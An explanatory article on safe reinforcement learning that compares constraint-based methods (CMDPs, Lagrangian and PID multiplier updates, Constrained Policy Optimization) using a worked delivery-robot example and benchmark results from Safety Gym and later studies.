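# Safe reinforcement learning: constraint-based methods compared with skills learned from offline demonstrations

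## What it means for a learning agent to be safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and learns to favour actions that score well. Researchers have applied it to games, robots, data-centre cooling and language-model fine-tuning. Outside a simulator, the agent's mistakes can injure people or break machines. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to limit this harm, both while the agent learns and after it is deployed.

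The methods fall into two broad families, with many methods in between. The first states safety as a constraint, requiring a measure of harm to stay under a limit. Much of its mathematics goes back to Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), a book about controllers with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. Such a controller optimises one objective and keeps the others within fixed bounds. The second family starts from recorded behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN among the first successes of this approach. In that 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University, a small neural network learned to drive a vehicle from camera images. The phrase "learning from demonstration" caught on after Schaal and Atkeson used it in 1997. The approach was originally attractive because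 it was convenient, since an expert can often show a task that they could not program. Researchers also hope that an agent that learns from people who avoid accidents will avoid them too.

### States, actions and rewards

At each time step the agent observes a state, such as a robot's position, speed and sensor readings, and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and returns a reward, which is a single number. This is a Markov decision process. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a randomised policy gives each action a probability. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in it.

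The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Many algorithms discount it: they multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. Chance plays a part in the environment and sometimes in the policy, so the return differs from one episode to the next, and the usual aim is to make its expected value as large as possible:

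J_R(π) = E[r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …]

### Keeping harm out of the reward

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why subtracting points for accidents is a poor way to discourage them. First, nobody can calculate beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns dangerous behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all. Second, a fixed penalty does nothing about accidents during training, even if the final policy is careful. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give the example of a chemical plant that might explode. The return represents the plant's yield, and they find it inappropriate to express an explosion in the same units when lives are at stake. A large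 penalty would generally steer the agent away from explosions, but the operator still would not know how likely one was.

The alternative is to record harm in a separate number, the cost. In Safety Gym, the set of simulated robot tasks that Ray and his co-authors released with their paper, the default cost is 1 on any step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone, and 0 on all other steps. The expected total cost of a policy, J_C(π), has the same form as the expected return, with costs in place of rewards. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the problem

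maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the cost limit, a number that the designer chooses. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit.

Someone still has to decide what counts as harm and write the cost function, so critics object that constraints only move the difficulty of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can learn costs from human judgements, just as it can learn rewards. They also conjecture that costs transfer better between tasks. For example, a cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next. This is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it. Any guarantee from a constraint-based method covers only the harms included in the cost function.

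### A robot with two routes

A small example shows what a CMDP allows. A delivery robot can take a short route, which earns a reward of 10 at an expected cost of 4, or a long route, which earns 6 at no cost. The cost limit is 1 per trip. Let p be the probability that the robot takes the short route. Then

expected reward = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

expected cost = 4p ≤ 1, so p ≤ 0.25

The reward grows with p, so the best choice is the largest p that the limit allows. The robot takes the short route on 25% of its trips, earns 7 on average and has an expected cost of exactly 1. A deterministic policy does worse, because "always short" breaks the constraint and "always long" earns only 6.

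The need to randomise is a general feature of CMDPs. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, connect it with problems that have several constraints, but the robot benefits from randomising with only one constraint. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses Altman's theorems to show that there is always an optimal policy with no more random actions than there are constraints. The robot therefore needs at most one random choice, the one between the routes.

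When the environment is small and its probabilities are known, a computer can solve such a problem exactly as a linear program whose unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state. A learning agent has to estimate the probabilities and expected costs as it goes. Many algorithms then guide it by multiplying the cost by a weight, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtracting the result from the reward.

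Suppose the short route runs for four steps through a corridor where people walk, and each of those steps costs 1. Three trips in four then cost nothing and the other costs 4, which is four times the limit. The average is 1, which meets the limit, although no single trip costs 1. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the cost represents. If it represents wear on the wheels, an average is the right thing to limit. If it represents danger to people in the corridor, the three trips that cost nothing don't reduce the danger to anyone who is there during the other trip.

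The same gap turns up in trained agents. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode, measuring the average cost both across all test episodes and in the costliest tenth. In a task where a simple robot drives to a series of targets among hazard zones, one algorithm had a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also earned little reward, and the algorithms that earned much more exceeded the limit even on average. These figures rest on three or four training runs per algorithm, with 100 test episodes for each run. The gap is not inevitable, since several methods kept even the worst tenth under the limit in simulated running and walking tasks.

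### Four requirements that are easy to confuse

"Safe" has at least four meanings in this literature, and the two-route robot behaves differently under each. In the table, any trip through the corridor counts as a failure.

| Requirement | Limit in the example | Share of short trips | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited expected total cost | 1 per trip | 25% | 7 |
| Limited cost at every step | 1 per step | 100% | 10 |
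| Limited probability of ever failing | 10% of trips | 10% | 6.4 |
| No violation at all | 0 | 0% | 6 |

A limit on the cost of every step suits immediate harms, such as a motor torque that wrecks a joint the first time the robot exceeds it. It does not imply a limit on the total. Each corridor step costs 1, so a step limit of 1 lets the robot use the corridor on every trip, at a total cost of 4 per trip. A limit on the expected total does not restrict single steps either. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about the standard CMDP and proposes turning the remaining cost limit into a threshold for the next action. A robot with a budget of 1 per trip would use it up on the first corridor step and could not take the second, so it would have to take the long route every time. Designers often enforce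 step limits with a separate component, such as a shield that blocks unsafe actions.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a step limit that must hold on average over many episodes from one that must hold with certainty in each episode. The 25% mixture would meet an average limit of 0.25 per step, but it would fail if that limit had to hold with certainty, because the robot still enters the corridor on some trips. Randomising therefore does not help when a limit must hold in every possible outcome, which *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) proves for environments whose probabilities are uncertain.

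A limit on the probability of ever failing has the form P(the agent enters an unsafe state at some point in the episode) ≤ δ. It applies to the share of episodes with a failure, while an expected cost usually counts unsafe steps. The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so an agent whose expected number stays below 0.1 fails in at most 10% of episodes. Wachi and colleagues note that replacing the probability limit with a limit on the expected number is conservative. In the example, the replacement is much stricter. Each short trip contains four unsafe steps, so a limit of 0.1 on the expected number allows the short route on only 2.5% of trips, while the probability limit allows it on 10%.

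Expected total cost equals the probability of failure if a failure ends the episode and incurs a single cost of 1, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's work, and later costs are not discounted (γ = 1). The total cost is then 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it does not. With γ = 0.99, a crash after 100 steps would add only 0.37 to the total. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that outside such special cases a limit on probability is a different problem, and they extend a training method to handle such limits directly.

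The requirement in the last row of the table is the strictest. Because costs are never negative, an expected total of zero means that violations have probability zero, and all four requirements are equivalent when the limit is zero. This requirement is hard to use because in many environments, chance events such as a gust of wind or a person stepping out mean that no policy can rule out a violation. Tests also cannot confirm that a policy meets it, since a policy that fails in 1% of episodes will still complete 100 test episodes without a failure about 37% of the time.

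### Safety in training and safety afterwards

Any of these requirements may apply only to the finished policy or to every policy the agent uses while learning. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) write the second, stronger version as J_C(π_n) ≤ d for every episode n, where π_n is the policy used in that episode. They observe that many CMDP algorithms satisfy the constraint only at the end of learning.

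Suppose the robot does not know what the short route costs, so it takes that route on its first 100 trips to find out, then uses the ideal mixture for the next 900. The first 100 trips cost 400 in total and the other 900 cost about 900, an average of 1.3 per trip. The final policy is optimal, but the robot broke the limit during training. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting both the final policy's cost and the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. They concede that a run which swings between very safe and very dangerous policies can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

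To respect the limit from the first trip, the robot needs some knowledge in advance. If its designer can guarantee that a short trip costs at most 10 on average, the robot can safely take that route 10% of the time. As it learns from its trips that the true figure is 4, it can raise the share to 25%. In a much richer version of this idea by Vignola and colleagues, the agent keeps a collection of models of its surroundings that fit the data so far and accepts only policies that satisfy the constraint in all of them. Their proof assumes that at least one policy is known from the start to be safe under every plausible model. Without some assumption of this kind, they argue, no policy can be certified safe before the agent has tried it.

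Mestres and colleagues obtain a weaker guarantee without a model of the environment. If the first policy is safe, later ones exceed the limit by at most a margin that depends on errors in the agent's estimates. More trial runs per update shrink part of that margin but do not remove systematic bias in the estimates. Confidence in the bound falls as the number of updates grows. The team trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone, so the hardware tests are evidence about finished policies rather than about learning safely on a real machine. They used a practical version of the method that does not meet all the assumptions of the proof. Under both guarantees, when the constraint is an expected cost, a training run can satisfy it at every stage and still contain single episodes with serious violations.

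### Where the agent's experience comes from

In online training, the agent collects its own data by repeatedly acting with its current policy, recording what happens and updating the policy. It can start with no data and test any action it is unsure about, but its mistakes have real consequences unless it trains in a simulator. Simulators have limits, and Ray and colleagues expected that the difficulty of simulating people, in particular, would push training into the real world.

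Offline data are recordings of behaviour by people, scripts or other agents, made before training. An agent that learns only from these recordings does not act in the environment during training, so its training causes no new accidents. Whether the resulting policy is safe depends on coverage, the degree to which the recordings contain the states and actions that the policy will encounter. If the delivery robot's logs show only trips by the long route, the robot cannot learn from them what happens in the corridor. A model that must still make predictions about the corridor is working out of distribution, on situations unlike those in its training data, and its predictions may be badly wrong.

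A demonstration is a recorded trajectory that serves as an example. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) notes that reinforcement learning commonly follows, to improve the cloned policy. Some collections include failed demonstrations, which may or may not be labelled, and Osa and colleagues point out that even an expert's recordings contain motions that the learner should not imitate. Trajectories also don't include the demonstrator's reasons. A person who always takes the longer route may be avoiding people in the corridor, or may just prefer that route.

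A skill is a compact code that a learned decoder turns into an action or a short sequence of actions. One code might produce the ten motor commands that take a robot wide around a corner. After the skills have been learned from offline data, a high-level policy learns by reinforcement which of them to use on a new task. With ten-step skills, an episode of 1,000 steps needs only 100 decisions, and the agent no longer has to discover useful movements by trying random actions. Many such systems add a skill prior, a model of which skills are likely in a given state, to keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour. If that behaviour was careful, the skills may be careful too, but this depends on where the agent uses them. A robot making a wide turn that was harmless in an empty hall can hit someone in a crowded one.

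## Pricing violations: Lagrangian methods and constrained policy updates

Many safe reinforcement-learning algorithms enforce a cost limit by penalizing the agent for its costs. The penalty per unit of cost is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. The algorithm raises λ while the agent's average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below, so the designer does not have to guess a penalty in advance. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes this Lagrangian approach as perhaps the most commonly used algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning. Constrained Policy Optimization instead restricts how far the policy can change in one update and picks the best change that it predicts will keep the cost within the limit.

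### From a limit to a price

For the problem "maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d", the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose an adversary sees the policy and then chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy's cost exceeds d, the bracket is positive, and the adversary can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the cost is within the limit, the adversary can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the reward. The policy that does best against this adversary is therefore the one with the highest reward among those within the limit.

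Lagrangian methods reverse the order, so that λ comes first and the policy responds to it:

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ max over π of L(π, λ) ]

The reversal is useful because the inner problem, with λ fixed, is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step. Any standard algorithm can work on it. The outer problem has only one unknown, and the slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d). Gradient descent with step size η moves λ against that slope:

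λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Taking the maximum with zero keeps the Lagrange multiplier from going negative, since a negative multiplier would reward the agent for unsafe events. Researchers call this rule dual ascent or dual descent, depending on their sign convention.

### The two-route robot under a moving price

The delivery robot earns 10 at a cost of 4 by the short route and 6 at no cost by the long one, with a limit of 1 per trip. If it takes the short route with probability p, then

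L = 6 + 4p − λ(4p − 1) = 6 + λ + 4p(1 − λ)

When λ is below 1, L grows with p, so the robot always takes the short route. When λ is above 1, it always takes the long one. At λ = 1, every mixture of the two routes gives the same L. This value of λ is also the gain in average reward per unit increase in the limit. Raising the limit by 0.1 allows the short route on another 2.5% of trips, which adds 0.1 to the average reward.

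The robot starts with λ = 0, chooses the better route for the current λ, and updates λ after every trip with η = 0.1. A trip on the short route exceeds the limit by 3, so λ rises by 0.3, while a trip on the long route is 1 below the limit, so λ drops by 0.1. If the robot breaks ties in favour of the long route, the first eight trips go as follows.

| Trip | λ before | Route | Cost | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
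| 1 | 0 | short | 4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | short | 4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | short | 4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | short | 4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | long | 0 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.1 | long | 0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.0 | long | 0 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.9 | short | 4 | 1.2 |

From the fourth trip on, the robot repeats one short trip and three long ones. Its average reward is 7 and its average cost is 1, which is optimal. But at any moment its policy is either "always short", which has four times the allowed cost, or "always long", which earns less reward than the limit allows, and neither is optimal. An engineer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets one of these two.

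The rule does give some control over total cost. Each update adds η times the excess cost to λ, so after any number of trips the total excess is at most the rise in λ divided by η. Here λ never exceeds 1.2, so with η = 0.1 the total excess never exceeds 1.2/0.1 = 12, however long the robot runs. A smaller η allows more excess. With η = 0.01, the robot takes 34 short trips before λ first exceeds 1, and by then the total excess is 102.

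### How PPO-Lagrangian uses the update

A deep reinforcement-learning agent cannot recompute its best policy after every trip. PPO-Lagrangian applies the price to proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves a neural-network policy by small steps. In each round it does the following:

1. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and records the rewards and costs.
2. It averages the total cost per episode to estimate J_C, then updates λ.
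3. It estimates two advantages for each action taken: how much more reward, and how much more cost, followed from that action than the policy would produce on average from the same state.
4. It makes actions with a high value of A_R − λA_C more likely and actions with a low value less likely. PPO clips its objective to remove the incentive for large changes in any action's probability.

Stooke and colleagues used separate networks to predict future reward and future cost, because a single network trained on r − λc would become outdated whenever λ changed. They also divided the combined objective by 1 + λ to prevent a large λ from causing huge policy changes.

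The estimate of J_C is noisy, and the policy takes many rounds to respond to a change in λ. Convergence proofs usually require λ to change much more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that the agent may therefore go through many policies that break the constraint before λ takes full effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly warns against mistaking a Lagrangian method for a hard safety filter.

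### When a correct price exists

Reversing the order of the minimum and maximum can change the answer to an optimisation problem. Write D(λ) for the largest value of L that any policy reaches at price λ. For every λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is at least as large as the best reward within the limit, and the difference between that reward and the smallest D(λ) is the duality gap. For the robot,

D(λ) = 10 − 3λ if λ ≤ 1, and 6 + λ if λ ≥ 1

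The smallest value of D is 7, at λ = 1, which equals the best mixture's reward, so there is no gap. If the robot could use only deterministic policies, D would be the same but the best permitted reward would be 6, leaving a gap of 1.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for CMDPs in general under three conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, the agent must be free to use any randomised policy, and some policy must meet every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). Reward and cost can be non-convex functions of the policy, so the proof instead describes each policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state. Reward and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies, and any blend of two policies' frequencies can be achieved by a third policy. The best achievable reward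 is therefore a concave function of the limits, so with the right multipliers the Lagrangian problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one.

The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. If the network can match any policy to within an error e, the loss is at most proportional to e/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.99 multiplies the error by 100. Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use do not satisfy even this condition, because they output only the mean and perhaps the variance of the action. Such a network cannot represent a policy that swerves left half the time and right the other half. The accompanying convergence proof also assumes that the learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for every value of the Lagrange multiplier.

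In a test of the theory, an agent in a small grid world could reach its goal over a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When the program found the exact best path for each penalty on violations, the gap nearly vanished. When it took a single learning step instead, the gap shrank more slowly and, as the theory predicts, would only come close to zero. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases. With a very coarse policy, which had to treat many neighbouring squares alike, the agent failed to learn the task.

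A learner that has found the correct multiplier can still settle on a policy that breaks the constraint. At λ = 1, the two-route robot's Lagrangian has the same value with 25% short trips as with 100%. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that non-convexity is not the cause, because the duality gap is still zero. The theorem gives a designer a reason to search for a multiplier, but it guarantees nothing about the policy in use when the search stops.

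### Constrained Policy Optimization

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) set out to keep every policy during training close to the limit. Their algorithm, CPO, extends trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits each update to a small trust region around the current policy. This region contains the policies whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the current policy is at most δ. Because these policies behave similarly, CPO can use data from the current policy to estimate a candidate's reward and cost without running it.

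Exact predictions would take too much computation for a large network, so CPO replaces them with straight-line approximations. Let Δθ be the change in the network's parameters, g the slope of the reward, b the slope of the cost, and H a matrix that converts parameter changes into divergence. Each update solves

maximise g·Δθ

subject to J_C(π) − d + b·Δθ ≤ 0 and ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ δ

If the cost limit does not restrict the update, CPO takes an ordinary TRPO step. If it does, the step ends on the boundary of the permitted region. Like the Lagrangian methods, CPO uses multipliers to find this step, but it calculates them from scratch at each update instead of adjusting them gradually. It then checks the step against sampled estimates and shortens it until those estimates satisfy the constraints.

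Sometimes an earlier error has left the policy so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region can bring it back. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces the predicted cost as fast as the trust region allows:

Δθ = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b

The two-route robot example shows the appeal of this approach. Suppose the robot stores p directly and the trust region lets it change p by at most 0.05 per update. Starting at 0.10, it moves to 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, then stays there because it predicts that any further increase would break the constraint. Starting at 0.50, it takes recovery steps down to 0.25. In both cases it reaches the optimal mixture without swinging between routes. However, the example is especially favorable to CPO because cost is exactly linear in p and the robot has the correct slope.

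For the general case, Achiam and colleagues proved a worst-case bound on the cost of the next policy, assuming that the algorithm solves the trust-region problem before the straight-line approximations:

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state, measured against the old policy. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the slack is

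0.1414 × 0.99 × 1 / 0.0001 ≈ 1,400

If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a guarantee of staying within 1,400 of the limit rules out nothing. The paper's own experiments used a discount of 0.995, which raises the slack to about 5,600 and the maximum possible total to 200. The value ε = 1 is only an illustration, and ε shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one. But reducing the slack from 1,400 to 1 would require an ε of about 0.0007 or, with ε = 1, a δ of about 5 billionths. The paper acknowledges that an update with a full theoretical guarantee would take steps too small to be practical. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still introduces CPO as a method that bounds the worst-case violation at each update, which is true, but the bound is too loose to give much indication of the costs to expect.

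The case for CPO therefore rests on experiments. In the original experiments, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every task. A Lagrangian baseline with the same trust region usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. Starting its multiplier at 1,000 prevented this in the simplest tasks but substantially reduced the reward. Fixed penalties did worse still. For a four-legged robot in the circle task, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost produced a policy with very high costs, and a penalty of 5 produced one that never learned to earn any reward.

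The CPO team expected approximation errors, so in most of the experimental tasks it added a safety margin to the cost. This margin was the probability, predicted by a second neural network, that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, describes a later variant called PCPO, whose update first takes the best step for reward alone and then projects the policy back onto the set of policies that satisfy the constraint.

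### The Safety Gym test of 2019

Two years after CPO appeared, Ray and colleagues compared it with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO on Safety Gym. Joshua Achiam, who led the CPO paper, also co-wrote the comparison. The 18 environments combined three simulated robots (a simple point robot, a wheeled car and a four-legged walker called Doggo) with three tasks and two densities of hazards. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, the cost limit was 25 per episode, and each algorithm trained three times per environment from different random seeds.

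The team scored each algorithm relative to ordinary PPO, which ignores costs and scores 1 on every measure. The return score is the final policy's reward divided by PPO's. The violation score is the amount by which the final cost exceeds the limit, divided by PPO's excess, so a policy that meets the limit scores 0. The cost-rate score is the cost rate during training divided by PPO's.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost rate | Constraint violation |
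|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.646 | 0.593 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.018 |

CPO kept most of the reward but removed only about 40% of the excess cost. The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. Under the test's rules, any agent that breaks the constraint ranks below every agent that meets it, so CPO ranked below the Lagrangian methods.

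Ray and colleagues attribute the result to approximation errors in CPO, which kept it from fully satisfying the constraint in nearly all the environments. They infer that Safety Gym is harder than the tasks in the 2017 paper, and they note that the Lagrangian methods worked fairly reliably despite their own approximation errors. One plausible reason is that λ accumulates the measured excess, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, until the policy responds. CPO instead recalculates its multipliers at each update, without using a record of earlier violations.

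The comparison was not entirely even, because the team ran CPO without the network that had predicted unsafe states in the original experiments. The team also tuned every algorithm's settings by hand and warned readers not to take the results as the best that each could do. Some algorithms also failed at their tasks, which the averages don't show. On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian had a return score of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.054, although the unconstrained algorithms learned to walk. A robot that makes no progress can easily meet a cost limit. On the point robot, which moves easily, TRPO-Lagrangian had a return score of 0.565 and a violation score of 0.014.

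According to the abstract of Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the benchmark exposed CPO's limits and led to an improved Lagrangian method.

### Controlling the price like a thermostat

The improvement starts from an account of why λ and the cost oscillate. Suppose the two-route robot adjusts p gradually, in proportion to the slope of L, while λ follows the usual rule in continuous time:

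dp/dt = 4(1 − λ)

dλ/dt = η(4p − 1)

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²p/dt² = −16η(p − 0.25)

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. The share of short trips swings around 25% forever, as long as p stays between 0 and 1 and λ stays positive. λ lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. It rises fastest when the cost is highest and peaks only when the cost has fallen back to the limit, so the robot overcorrects. In most problems the reward and cost curves have some curvature, which acts as friction and can make the swings die out, but the two-route problem has no curvature.

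Stooke and colleagues recognised the standard update as an integral controller, one that reacts only to the accumulated error. Engineers usually combine this with two other reactions in a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, a device common in thermostats and industrial plants. Applied to the multiplier, the rule becomes

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Δ is the current excess, J_C − d. I is the running total of the excess, kept at or above zero. ∂ is the increase in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D weight Δ, I and ∂ respectively. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

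The proportional term supplies the missing friction. In the two-route problem, with K_I in the role of η, it turns the spring equation into

d²p/dt² = −16K_I(p − 0.25) − 16K_P dp/dt

and the swings now die away. The derivative term lets the price react before the agent breaks the constraint. If the limit is 25 and the cost climbs from 10 to 20, Δ is still negative, but ∂ is 10 and pushes λ upwards. The integral term remains necessary, because without it the cost could settle permanently above the limit.

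In Safety Gym, the team saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most environments under the ordinary update. Raising its step size reduced the swings, but at high values λ jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillation while the reward stayed high over a wide range of step sizes. It also reduced the total excess cost during training in the four environments where the team varied the settings. In Doggo's button-pressing task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. The team ran each setting in the main comparisons four times and chose the gains by hand.

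A second problem is that the right price depends on the units of reward. If the two-route robot earned 100 and 60 instead of 10 and 6, the critical price would be 10, and with steps of 0.3 the robot would need 34 short trips to reach it instead of four. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient. In their test on a point robot, multiplying or dividing the rewards by 10 then barely changed the course of training.

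PID control has done less well in outside tests. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposed a competing method, found no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a car robot, both earned a reward of 2.91. The average cost was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without, but the cost that only 1% of episodes exceeded was 83 with PID control and 64 without.

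### Eight tasks and 2,480 training runs

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) is the largest comparison of the two updates. It uses PPO on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. A point robot navigates among hazards in four of the tasks, and a simulated body runs under a speed limit in the other four.

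For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to measure how much reward an agent could earn at each level of cost. They then trained agents at two cost limits per task, using the gradient update, the PID update and the fixed multiplier that had looked best for that limit. They used ten random seeds for each setting, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

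The best multiplier and the shape of the trade-off differed widely between tasks. In a circling task, tightening the limit made little difference to reward until the cost fell to about 20, after which reward dropped steeply. In a button-pressing task, reward fell at a roughly constant rate as the cost was reduced. A cost limit of 25 can therefore be lenient in one task and severe in another, and a benchmark that uses a single limit may favour whichever method performs best near that limit. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at least two limits for every task.

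No update rule was best throughout. The navigation task PointGoal1, in which the robot drives to a series of targets, shows how much the limit matters:

| Cost limit | Method | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | fixed multiplier | 5.80 | 8.49 |
| 10 | gradient update | 6.62 | 9.06 |
| 10 | PID update | 22.34 | 27.47 |
| 25 | fixed multiplier | 23.80 | 25.48 |
| 25 | gradient update | 22.83 | 25.52 |
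| 25 | PID update | 24.73 | 30.84 |

With a cost limit of 10, the PID agents received more than three times as much reward as the gradient agents, but their cost was nearly three times the limit. With a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded it, two of them narrowly. PID control did better in other tasks. In one, a four-legged "ant" receives reward for running and incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit. With a cost limit of 25, the PID agents averaged a cost of 18.6, while the gradient agents averaged 27.75 for only slightly more reward.

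These results do not settle whether PID control works. The PID agents in PointGoal1 had almost the same cost under both limits, which suggests that the controller was barely responding. Its proportional and integral gains were both 0.0001, and its derivative gain was zero, so it could not react to rising costs before they exceeded the limit. At these gains, an excess cost of 17 adds only about 0.0017 to the integral part of λ at each update. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 in their main comparison, although differences in how the two programs scale costs could explain part of the gap. Spoor and colleagues chose their values as the most common configuration in practice and acknowledge that not testing others is a limitation. Their results do show that an engineer cannot rely on these defaults to keep the cost under the limit.

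The results also varied widely between seeds. A method that meets the limit on average can produce individual agents that break it, and the paper raises the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the real one. This would add a safety margin, but its size would have to be set from test runs because the Lagrangian method does not determine it.

### Newer ways to damp the oscillation

Two methods from 2026 try to stabilise the multiplier without relying on well-chosen PID gains. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control, a technique from control engineering. The controller continuously estimates the combined effect on the cost of everything other than λ, such as noise or a shift in the policy, and adjusts λ to cancel it. It also replaces the fixed limit with a target that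 starts at the agent's current cost and moves smoothly down to the true limit. This avoids an abrupt correction at the start of training, but deliberately allows costs above the limit early on.

The team tested the controller with four learning algorithms in simulated tasks and measured the share of training during which the cost was above the limit. Five of the resulting comparisons show the range:

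| Algorithm and task | Ordinary update | PID | Disturbance rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, car pushing a box | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| TRPO, car pushing a box | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| PPO, racing car driving to goals | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, racing car driving to goals | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| TD3, racing car driving to goals | 75% | 73% | 71% |

TD3, in the last row, is an algorithm that reuses old experience. It hardly benefited in the racing-car task, but in the box-pushing task its share of training above the limit fell from 81% with the ordinary update to 41%. According to the abstract, the method reduces how often the agent breaks the constraint by up to 74%, but in these two tasks even the best combination was over the limit for 29% of training. The advantage persisted in finished policies for a simulated swimmer, where the share fell from 28% with PID control to 14% for PPO, and from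 38% to 12% for TRPO. The controller also has its own settings, and changing how fast the target declines moved the share of training above the limit between 33% and 63% in the racing-car task with PPO, although every value tested beat PID control.

The other method deals with limits that must hold in every state. A single multiplier penalizes violations equally throughout the environment, which makes the agent too timid in safe places and too bold in dangerous ones. Some algorithms therefore train a neural network to output a separate multiplier for each state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this makes oscillation worse. When the network raises the multiplier in one state, it also raises it in similar states, including safe ones. When the policy moves elsewhere, the network can forget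 the multipliers it learned for states that are still dangerous.

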